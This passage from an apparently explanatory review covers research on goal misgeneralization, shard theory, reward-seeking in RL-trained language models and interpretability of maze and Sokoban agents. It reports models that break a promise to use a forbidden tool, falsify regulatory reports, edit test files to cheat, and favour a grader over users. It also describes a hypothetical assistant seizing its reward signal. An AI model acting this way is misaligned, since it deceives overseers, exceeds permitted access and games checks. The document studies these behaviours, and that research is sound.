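where λ is the complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple, wrong policy can win early and must lose eventually. The switch comes when n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. Suppose the complexities are 126 and 329, as in the second and third stages. If going to the corner costs 0.1 of regret per episode, the learner switches after about 20,000 episodes. If the proxy fails less often and costs 0.01, the switch takes about 250,000, and at 0.001 it takes about 3 million. Gradient descent isn't this idealized learner, and nobody has yet worked out the exact relation between them, but the illustration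 fits the finding that rare failures go uncorrected for so long.

The results bear on Ruthenis's claim that an agent's goal gets closer to G as training continues. His critics doubted that a series of small improvements would lead from a proxy to the target. In these experiments one did, and agents trained on some mixes with more randomly placed cheese skipped the corner-seeking stage. But the proxy failed in a large share of episodes, and the intended goal was a single visible object. An engineer who stopped training at checkpoint 2,000 in the main example would have had a corner-seeking agent that looked finished because its scores had levelled off.

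Elliott and colleagues add an opposing conjecture. An agent trained in many environments it can recognize could learn a separate policy for each. But gathering resources in all of them may be simpler, and if so, training could favour that even though it earns less reward. Varied training would then produce the resource gathering that Ruthenis expects, but not the commitment to the target.

### One behaviour from several routines

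An agent that always finds the cheese might follow one general rule or several local ones. A follow-up by the same group, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), looked for this difference inside the network. A susceptibility measures how much the complexity of one part of the network would change if training included slightly more episodes with a given starting position. The network probably processes positions with similar susceptibilities in similar ways.

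When the agents first reached the third stage, the positions fell into two clusters. In one, the old corner-seeking policy already worked, with the mouse below or to the right of the cheese, while the other needed new behaviour. The agents' policy was nearly perfect in both clusters, which suggests that the network had added a new routine alongside an older one.

That is roughly what shard theory would predict, but the evidence is mixed. Agents trained only with random cheese had no corner habit to inherit, yet about 79 per cent of them treated one or two directions differently from the rest, and those directions varied from run to run. The clusters also tended to merge as training continued, although the behaviour hardly changed. This looks a little like Ruthenis's value compilation, in which local rules give way to a more general one. But in a separate test, Elliott and colleagues altered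 the network's internal activity to push the mouse off course, and resistance still varied by direction at the end of training, which complicates that reading. The resistance was also more uneven in agents that had skipped the corner stage, the opposite of what we would expect if an inherited corner habit caused the unevenness.

The follow-up also found that a few starting positions strongly affected how many agents reached the third stage. In these, the cheese is one square from the corner and the mouse is against a wall that leads there, so a mouse heading for the corner ends up right beside the cheese. Of 105 agents that trained normally, 91.4 per cent reached the third stage. When the researchers removed these positions, only 67.0 per cent of 100 agents did. Removing matching positions at the opposite corner made no significant difference, and 89.0 per cent reached the stage. A likely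 reason is that a mouse beside the cheese can reach it with one stray move, which training then reinforces. If so, the best variety for correcting a proxy includes cases where following the proxy brings the agent very close to the target.

### Goals that survive retraining

The agents described so far trained on one mix of levels. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the goal partway through training. They trained 12 agents to find one object each in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

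The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73 per cent of the others. Leon Lang's formula for bidding shards gives the same kind of pattern if one shard adds a fixed amount for red and another for crosses, so this result does not show that an agent has a single goal.

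The agents' values depended on their whole training history. After retraining with a second object, the agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first, even those the second lacked. If both objects shared a feature, such as being red, retraining strengthened the attraction to red, and the agent learned less about the second object's shape than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. Similarly, retraining the delivery robot after a complaint might leave its old habit in place, and the habit could reappear wherever the new training doesn't oppose it.

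These results support the shard theorists' emphasis on the order of experience. They also offer mild encouragement that designers can predict the outcome, which Lawrence Chan doubted. Brown and Young built a model with a few adjustable quantities that follow the reward through each stage of training, and it predicted the agents' preferences well, even for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. But which features agents come to prefer still depends on the details. Brown and Young's agents mostly went by shape, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line mostly went by colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

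### After training stops

These experiments don't test the heuristic generator, the strongest part of Ruthenis's argument. The networks in the CoinRun, regret and stagewise experiments keep no memory from one moment to the next. An agent that runs past a hundred coins can't count its failures, as the network in gwern's T-maze can, and then try something else. Varied training gave some of these agents a better goal before their parameters were frozen, but with this design it couldn't have given them a way to detect afterwards that the goal was wrong.

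*CoinRun* describes one agent whose learning algorithm, ACE, kept running on levels where the coin had moved. ACE received no reward information from those levels, but *CoinRun* reports that it generalized to the correct goal. The designers supplied the correction by leaving the algorithm on, so this is a case of training that continues during use. Testing whether an agent can learn to correct itself would require a network with memory and a world too complicated for stored habits to be enough.

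## What varied reinforcement learning selects for in language models

The game-playing agents each had to find one kind of object and had no information about being scored. Companies train language models on a much wider mix of tasks. Hidden tests may check the code a model writes for one task, and a second model may rate its reply in another. By then, the company has already trained the model on a great deal of text about tests and ratings.

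Reinforcement learning on varied tasks might teach a model to want what its designers intended. It might instead teach separate tricks for each kind of task, or a general concern with the grader, which is whatever process scores the model's work. This general concern is called reward-seeking, and it is easily confused with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that either can occur without the other. The boat that circled in a lagoon was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers faking its test results, decides that the grader would probably notice, and then writes proper code.

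### How a way of thinking spreads

The 2025 behavioral selection model treats an AI's decisions as the product of many patterns of thought that gain or lose influence during training. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that earns reward. This is close to the shard view, since a shard is one kind of pattern that can gain influence this way. But the model also allows for patterns that earn reward almost everywhere, such as "find out what the grader checks".

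A simple formula shows how fast a pattern spreads. Suppose that a model reasons about reward in a fraction p of its attempts at a task. Its average reward is s when it does so and l when it relies on skills specific to that task. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay that builds a mathematical toy model of this process, calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. The average reward over all attempts is

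R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

The average push that training gives to the habit of reasoning about reward equals the covariance between that reasoning and receiving reward. This is p(1 − p)(s − l), where p is the share of attempts that show the habit, and s and l are the average rewards with and without it. The push is weak while the habit is rare, as it is for any action an agent seldom tries. If the habit appears in 1 per cent of attempts and raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.5, the push is only about 0.0025.

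A model may pass its tests equally well whether it wants to help the user, wants reward, or has some long-term goal and expects good scores to help it later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training favours about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It considers long-term scheming less direct, since the model has to work out that scoring well serves its real goal.

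### From one environment to a hundred

*Physics of RL* lets the two skills improve during training as well. Each of the three quantities, p, s and l, depends on one adjustable number through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If these numbers are z, x and y, and training follows the slope of R, they change at the following rates:

dz/dt = a₁ · p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = a₂ · p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = a₃ · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

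The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ are learnabilities, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training. In the second and third equations, a skill improves only when the model uses it. With the numbers above and equal learnabilities, y rises about 75 times as fast as z or x, because the model uses its local skill in 99 per cent of attempts. In a single environment, the local skill will often catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can still win if its initial advantage is large enough or if its skill improves very quickly.

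Adding environments changes the balance when learning in one carries over to another. Suppose there are N environments, and an update in one has c times its usual effect in each of the others. If these effects add up, the effective learning rate is

a × (1 + (N − 1)c)

With c = 0.1 and 100 environments, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The habit of reasoning about reward grows 10.9 times as fast in each environment as it would if the model trained on that environment alone. Training on the other 99 environments does not strengthen a skill that doesn't transfer.

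The shared habit keeps its advantage when the total amount of training is fixed. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 10,000 updates. If it spreads them over 100 environments, each local skill gets 100 updates instead of 10,000. The shared habit also gets 100 direct updates in each environment, but transfer from the other environments raises the effective number to 1,090. Both get less practice per environment than before, but the local skill loses far more.

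*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general account of why traits become more or less common in training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures on a trait, and the researchers checked it on a range of training pipelines and models. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing them.

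### Critical diversity

The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. It depends heavily on how often the model reasons about reward at the start of training.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Let s be 0.5 and l be 0.25, let all the learnabilities be 1, and suppose that only the habit of reasoning about reward transfers, with c = 0.1. The habit has to become common before the local skill reaches 0.5, because after that it no longer helps. While p is small, it grows at a rate of about

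K · p² · (s − l), where K = 1 + (N − 1)c

The gap between s and l shrinks as the local skill improves, and its sum over the time it takes to close is about 0.67. Solving the equation shows that the habit of reasoning about reward takes off if K × 0.67 is greater than 1 divided by the habit's starting frequency. If the model starts by reasoning about reward in 1 per cent of attempts, K must be about 150, which requires roughly 1,500 environments. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, it needs about 15,000 environments. Fewer would be enough if the skill of reward-seeking also carried over.

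*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern. The critical diversity falls as the starting frequency rises, following a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Further simulations, with up to 10,000 environments, produced the same kind of relationship when each environment had its own starting skills and transfer between two environments depended on how similar they were. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulations rescaled the distances between environments to keep the critical diversity manageable.

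A rare habit can become dominant if enough environments reinforce it. In the argument about shards, this only partly answers the objection that models seldom try reward-seeking at first, because a habit that never occurs can't be reinforced in any environment.

### What the result takes for granted

The toy model makes several assumptions that real training may not satisfy.

| Assumption | If it is false |
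|---|---|
| Reasoning about reward earns more than local skill at first, or improves faster | Training weakens the habit, and transfer spreads the weakening |
| It transfers at least as well as local skill | More environments may help local skill more |
| Transfers add up | The hundredth coding environment may contribute much less than the second |
| Improving a local skill doesn't improve reward-seeking | Reward-seeking wins more easily |
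| Each attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't | A passing thought about the grader may have little effect on the answer |
| The model can work out what earns reward | Thinking about the grader doesn't help much |
| Extra reasoning costs nothing | A penalty for long answers may favour quick habits |

The model also trains on all its environments at once, but a trial with progressively harder tasks led to much the same conclusions.

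A commenter on the essay thought that it should account for how much learning and reasoning each strategy requires, and showed that this could favour either reward-seeking or local skills. If one general method replaces a thousand local skills, it saves a lot of learning, and training should favour it. But a model that knows exactly what the tests check still has to write a program that passes them. If reward-seeking depends on local skill in this way, the model might do better to improve that skill and skip the extra reasoning.

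Another commenter noted that arithmetic also generalizes widely but isn't reward-seeking. This is a serious limit on what the mathematics can show, because the equations don't identify the widespread habit as a concern with reward and could equally describe a habit of working out what the user needs. If that habit helped in every environment, varied training would favour it over local tricks too. The toy model gives a reason to expect general motives from varied training, but predicting whether they will be aimed at G or at the grader requires further assumptions about how much reward each kind of motive earns and how common each is at the start.

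### When two motives earn the same reward

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, analysed this choice with another toy model. It includes an aligned way of thinking, a misaligned one that behaves identically in training, and an ineffective one that usually fails. Since the first two earn the same reward, whichever is more common at the start grows faster.

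Suppose ineffective thinking always fails, while aligned and misaligned thinking always succeed. The model starts by using aligned thinking in 6 per cent of attempts and misaligned thinking in 4 per cent. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.1, and each successful way of thinking beats it by 0.9. Training reinforces each in proportion to its frequency multiplied by that margin, which is 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 for aligned thinking and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 for misaligned thinking. This difference widens the gap between them, and by the time the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of its successes come from aligned thinking. If the starting rates had been swapped, misaligned thinking would have had that share, and the company would have seen the same rise in scores.

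Real training estimates these pushes from a limited number of attempts, so luck affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations with small samples, runs that began with two equally common successful actions ended up strongly favouring whichever happened to turn up early.

The outcome changes if the wrong behaviour receives more reward. In another of Geodesic's cases, the model can solve 80 per cent of its tasks honestly, but a cheat works on all of them, so the average reward is 0.8 for honest attempts and 1 for cheating. A model that starts out equally likely to try either usually learns to cheat. One that rarely cheats at first learns to solve the tasks honestly and may look well trained for a long time, but with enough further training it learns to cheat anyway, at least if the probability of cheating never falls to zero.

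So the result depends both on what the model is like when reinforcement learning begins and on how often the grader's scores conflict with what the designers want. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that designers might preserve good motives even in environments that reward bad behaviour, because training constrains a model's motives less tightly than its actions. Geodesic's toy model covers only one task, though, so it can't show whether training on varied tasks would make good motives easier or harder to preserve.

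### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that cares about users and one that cares about its grader will write the same code as long as the code users want also gets a high grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two motives by changing what models believe about users and about the grader.

Stating the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested. In one trial by Højmark and colleagues, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as true.

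They began with trivial choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, while a second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy wrote comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

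Højmark and colleagues needed a second party because the documents in earlier trials gave only one party's preference, so they couldn't tell whom the model was trying to please. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. They then used about 4,600 documents for each party, matched for length. None described how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

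They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law), and two directions of disagreement. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

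Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from the documents, since that should have affected the other pairings too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on longer exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

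### A promise and a restricted tool

In the most striking test, which involved honesty, a supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The copies broke their promise at the following rates.

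| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task completed | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the extra training as it did in the 87 per cent condition. The documents mainly made the model honest when it believed that honesty would score well. In that condition it also went against what it had learned about its developers' wishes. Its honesty there is a poor guide to what it would do under a different grader.

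In one transcript, a late model recalled that the leadership treated every broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't do the task, noted that the tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, but they calculated the rates from about 300 attempts in each condition. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

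Models don't always mention the grader in their reasoning when they act to satisfy it. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues describe an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, stray data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

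### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method on known cases, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training may have been too weak to reverse it.

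Two models from Redwood Research provided a better test because Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained them. Redwood had rewarded both for passing unit tests, which check parts of a program, and they had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of building lists was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In its version of Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b version had learned to cheat more strongly.

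Redwood's models also complicate the argument from variety. They had trained only on coding tasks, yet one became extremely sensitive to the grader. Apparently, a grader that is easy to exploit can encourage reward-seeking even without varied training. This is compatible with *Physics of RL*, where a large enough advantage is sufficient for reward-seeking even in a single environment.

The o3 result has a related limitation. It compares earlier and later points in one run, so it doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training. To do that, researchers would have to give matched models the same amount of training on narrow and broad mixes. *Physics of RL* suggests starting with smaller models in which researchers can set the advantage of reward-seeking and measure how well it transfers, before moving to full-scale runs.

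The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is evidence against the view that such training automatically produces reward-seeking, but the null result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a new model might show no gap only because the method suits it poorly.

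There is some more direct evidence that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier to exploit and others, and both this difference and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. That fits the toy model's assumption that reward-seeking has an advantage, although suppressing the representation might also have disrupted other useful reasoning.

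### A better grader may not be enough

Improving the grader until it rewards only what the designers want would stop training from rewarding cheating. But a model that aims to satisfy the grader would still get full marks, because it would behave well for as long as it expected good behaviour to score well.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted a model to game its tests, discarded every answer that did so, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers, using prompts that no longer encouraged gaming. The model then gamed tests more often than before. Although the answers were honest, the reasoning that led to them discussed gaming more than usual, and the training reinforced that reasoning along with the answers.

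The experiment shows that training can strengthen a way of thinking even when the resulting actions are exactly what the designers wanted. That finding supports Turner's picture of reward as a chisel, although the experiment isn't a direct test of reinforcement learning with a perfect grader, because it trained a model to imitate selected answers. It also makes the o3 results more worrying, because they can't be blamed entirely on graders that reward the wrong actions.

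Designers can also change a model's training instructions. Inoculation prompting explicitly permits the exploit that the grader would reward, so a model that uses it is still following instructions. *Fitness-Seekers* presents this as a way to help aligned motives compete. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy that can still lead to bad behaviour in other situations.

### An aim at the grader

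In CoinRun, moving the coin during training exposed the agents that had only learned to run right. Nothing similar will expose a competent reward-seeker in training, because the correct behaviour there is whatever earns the most reward. Choosing levels by regret wouldn't help, since an agent that always gets the most reward available has zero regret on every level. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a broader set of training tasks would remove reward-seeking. They could detect it only by giving the grader and the developers opposing preferences and checking whose the model followed.

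The toy model gives Ruthenis's argument some support, because it describes one way that varied training could replace local proxies with an aim that holds across contexts. But that aim would be at the grader rather than at the natural goal he had in mind. He did allow that some rewards imply no natural goal, and a language model's training may be close to that case. Passing unit tests, solving equations and pleasing a rater have little in common except a grader's approval, unless the model has a good general idea of what people want from it.

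Schoen, a co-author of the o3 work, notes that there isn't always one grader that a model could have in mind, so the grader may not be a single target either. But many coding environments do have a literal grading program, and models reason about it and look for it.

Shard theorists can point out that reward-seeking seems to depend on context. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. A model might rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its coding exercises. Such a model would have a wide-reaching reward shard but could still have other shards. The 87 per cent figure also doesn't meet the standard Turner set for refuting his claim about reward, because the model could score well by finishing the task and didn't have to choose between the two. The o3 results support Turner's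 decision to withdraw the argument that thoughts about reward would come too late to matter, since the influence of those thoughts grew in at least one large run.

It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do once nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues think its behaviour would no longer have a fixed target, because the approval it had been pursuing would be undefined. *Physics of RL* allows for a more benign outcome, in which the model asks what a good grader would reward if there were one. A commenter illustrated the range of possible behaviour with a health assistant trained on a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might suggest sensible exercise, force the user to walk all day, or take control of the reward signal and ignore the user. The essay's reply was that even the sensible assistant could be a reward-seeker, since the term describes how a model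 reasons and leaves open whether it behaves well.

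## What is found inside small trained networks

Most evidence about what trained agents aim at comes from their behaviour. In networks with a few million parameters, researchers can also find the internal activity that represents a piece of cheese or a planned route, change it, and watch what the agent does. This is a more direct way to investigate whether an agent contains several context-dependent goals, a planner with one target, or both.

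### A mouse at a fork

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the study most directly inspired by shard theory, examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. Alex Turner supervised the work. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. It receives the whole maze as input and has no memory.

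When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. To find out what makes the difference, Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the fork, or closer to the fork in a straight line. A simple statistical model used these three distances to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese.

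| What the model uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always predicts "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| All but the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All but the steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| All but the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The straight-line distance matters most for testing shard theory. A planner that wanted the cheese as soon as possible would consider only the number of steps, since walls can make the route to nearby cheese long. The team had predicted from shard theory that the straight-line distance would matter too, because seeing cheese nearby would trigger a cheese shard. The prediction was correct, but the table shows that this distance adds only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues also looked at 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. A shorter straight-line distance went with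 more cheese-seeking in nine networks, made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

The team also expected the mouse to be less likely to go to the cheese when the fork was far from the corner, because it had earned all its rewards near there. The first analysis, in a post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, found that it was more likely to do so after accounting for the other distances. The team couldn't explain why.

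### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values move when the cheese moves. Mini and colleagues tested these 11 by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

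The researchers then raised a single number, out of 32,768, at a chosen position in one channel. The mouse often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path. Across all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A mouse with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. The edits worked best near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

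Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze. They call the difference a cheese vector. When they subtracted it from the network's activity, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and went toward the top right corner. Adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by opening a path to the extreme top right, and adding that vector made the mouse more likely to go there. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, they got both effects.

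### Whether these are shards

The post describes a conflict between a "cheese shard" and a "top-right corner shard", and suggests that channels like the one the team edited are "subshards", or parts of the cheese shard. The paper says instead that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. The post also corrects the team's early view that the network had just two goals, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner.

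The statistics are weak evidence for shards, because any network whose output depends on several features of its input will be partly predictable from those features. A mouse that scored every destination with one fixed formula, based on the destination's distance from the cheese and the corner, could produce the same table. Members of the team later suggested that the mouse's priorities might change as it moves through a maze, but they called this an underdeveloped hypothesis. Such changes would be harder to explain with a fixed formula.

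The edits are stronger evidence because they change the network itself, but it's unclear what they change. One reader of the post asked why the edited channel should count as part of a motive to seek cheese rather than as the network's belief about where the cheese is. The results mostly support the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place. A false belief about where the cheese is would also redirect a planner whose only goal was cheese. The corner vector is better evidence of a separate motive, since the corner has no object for the network to detect, but it may also work by changing what the network represents about the maze.

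*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers an explanation that may not need a corner goal. It points to a later channel whose total activity is high when the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese. In mazes like those in training, a total above 30 means the cheese is almost certainly up, but this doesn't hold in other mazes. If the last layers treat a high total as "go up", the mouse could end up near the corner without representing the corner as a destination.

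These readings are hard to decide between because, as *Exploring shard like behavior* notes, nobody has settled which mechanisms in a network would make up a shard. The maze study shows that researchers can weaken one influence on a network's choices and leave another working, and that the balance between the two depends on the situation. That fits the basic claim of shard theory, but it doesn't rule out a single scoring rule that covers both influences.

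### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied agents that play Sokoban using a DRC, a type of network with a memory. The version they mainly studied repeats its calculations three times before each move. The agents' training was model-free, meaning that nobody gave them a model of the game or a routine for searching through moves.

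*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity, to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. When they drew these predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes between boxes and targets. In some levels, the agent gave up a blocked route for a longer one or switched a box to a different target. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves.

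To show that the routes cause behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The agent normally takes the short way. They changed the network's activity so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With random changes of similar size, the figures were 28 to 34 per cent for walking and 4 to 32 per cent for pushing.

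Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They say a network causally represents a plan if a simple model, called a probe, can predict its future actions from its activity, and if changing that activity changes the actions to match. To search, a network must also produce several complete or partial plans, evaluate them and choose the best. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. On difficult levels, editing the network's activity to change a box's direction worked in 49 per cent of cases on average. The network often didn't make pushes that would have left the level unsolvable, so they also tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them, which raised the figure to 82.5 per cent. They found no representation of how good each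 plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store planned paths. One of them, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The network builds its paths in four ways:

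- Filters that respond to boxes and targets start short paths next to them.
- Other filters lengthen the paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
- Where two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. This is reasonable, but it depends on how strictly one defines "search". The network does compare paths, but it selects whichever connects a box to a target first. Although training deducted 0.1 for every step, the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network usually selects short paths only because they take less time to grow, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two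 paths. The planner therefore uses a proxy of its own, since it selects paths by how soon they connect and not by how short they are. The network also supports Turner's view that simple heuristics can combine into something intelligent, because rules like "continue in the same direction until something blocks the way" produce most of its planning.

### Foraging in an unfamiliar world

Sokoban practically forces an agent to look ahead. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a looser task called ForageWorld, in which an agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators on a 96 × 96 grid. It sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, and each episode takes place in a new arena. At every step, it earns 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one below half. The network has a memory but no built-in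 planner.

In a new arena, the trained agent explored in loops from its starting point, then walked directly between patches of food it had found. It preferred patches it had visited recently and those where it had seen many cows, and avoided those where it had met predators. The researchers had frozen its parameters, so it adapted using its memory.

The evidence for planning in this study is that a simple decoder, reading the agent's memory, could predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead with better than chance accuracy. That is a weaker sense of "plan" than in the Sokoban work. An agent moving regularly between two patches would have a predictable position even if it wasn't planning, and successful decoding doesn't show that the agent acts on the information. The result also depended on an extra training task in which the network predicted its current position relative to its starting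 point. Without that task, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agent did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, an account of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe planning in ForageWorld as advantageous but not required, and say that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish it from a simple heuristic.

### Whose goal the planner serves

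The Sokoban network can't settle the dispute between Ruthenis and his critics over what a planner serves, because it was trained for only one goal. Its planner can handle new destinations, since the targets are in different places in each level. But the filters that start a path respond to the appearance of target squares, and nobody has shown that the network could plan to put boxes anywhere else. There may be no single place where an engineer could insert a different goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the representation that a probe had identified as the next target, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only about 5 per cent of cases.

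The Sokoban network can correct its plans to a limited extent. After the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on it, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This process corrects routes that don't lead to the targets, but it can't detect when the targets themselves are the wrong goal.

ForageWorld looks more like what the critics describe, since the agent uses the same memory and navigation to find food at one moment and water at another. But keeping four levels above half could also count as a single goal, and the decoding results don't show which description is better.

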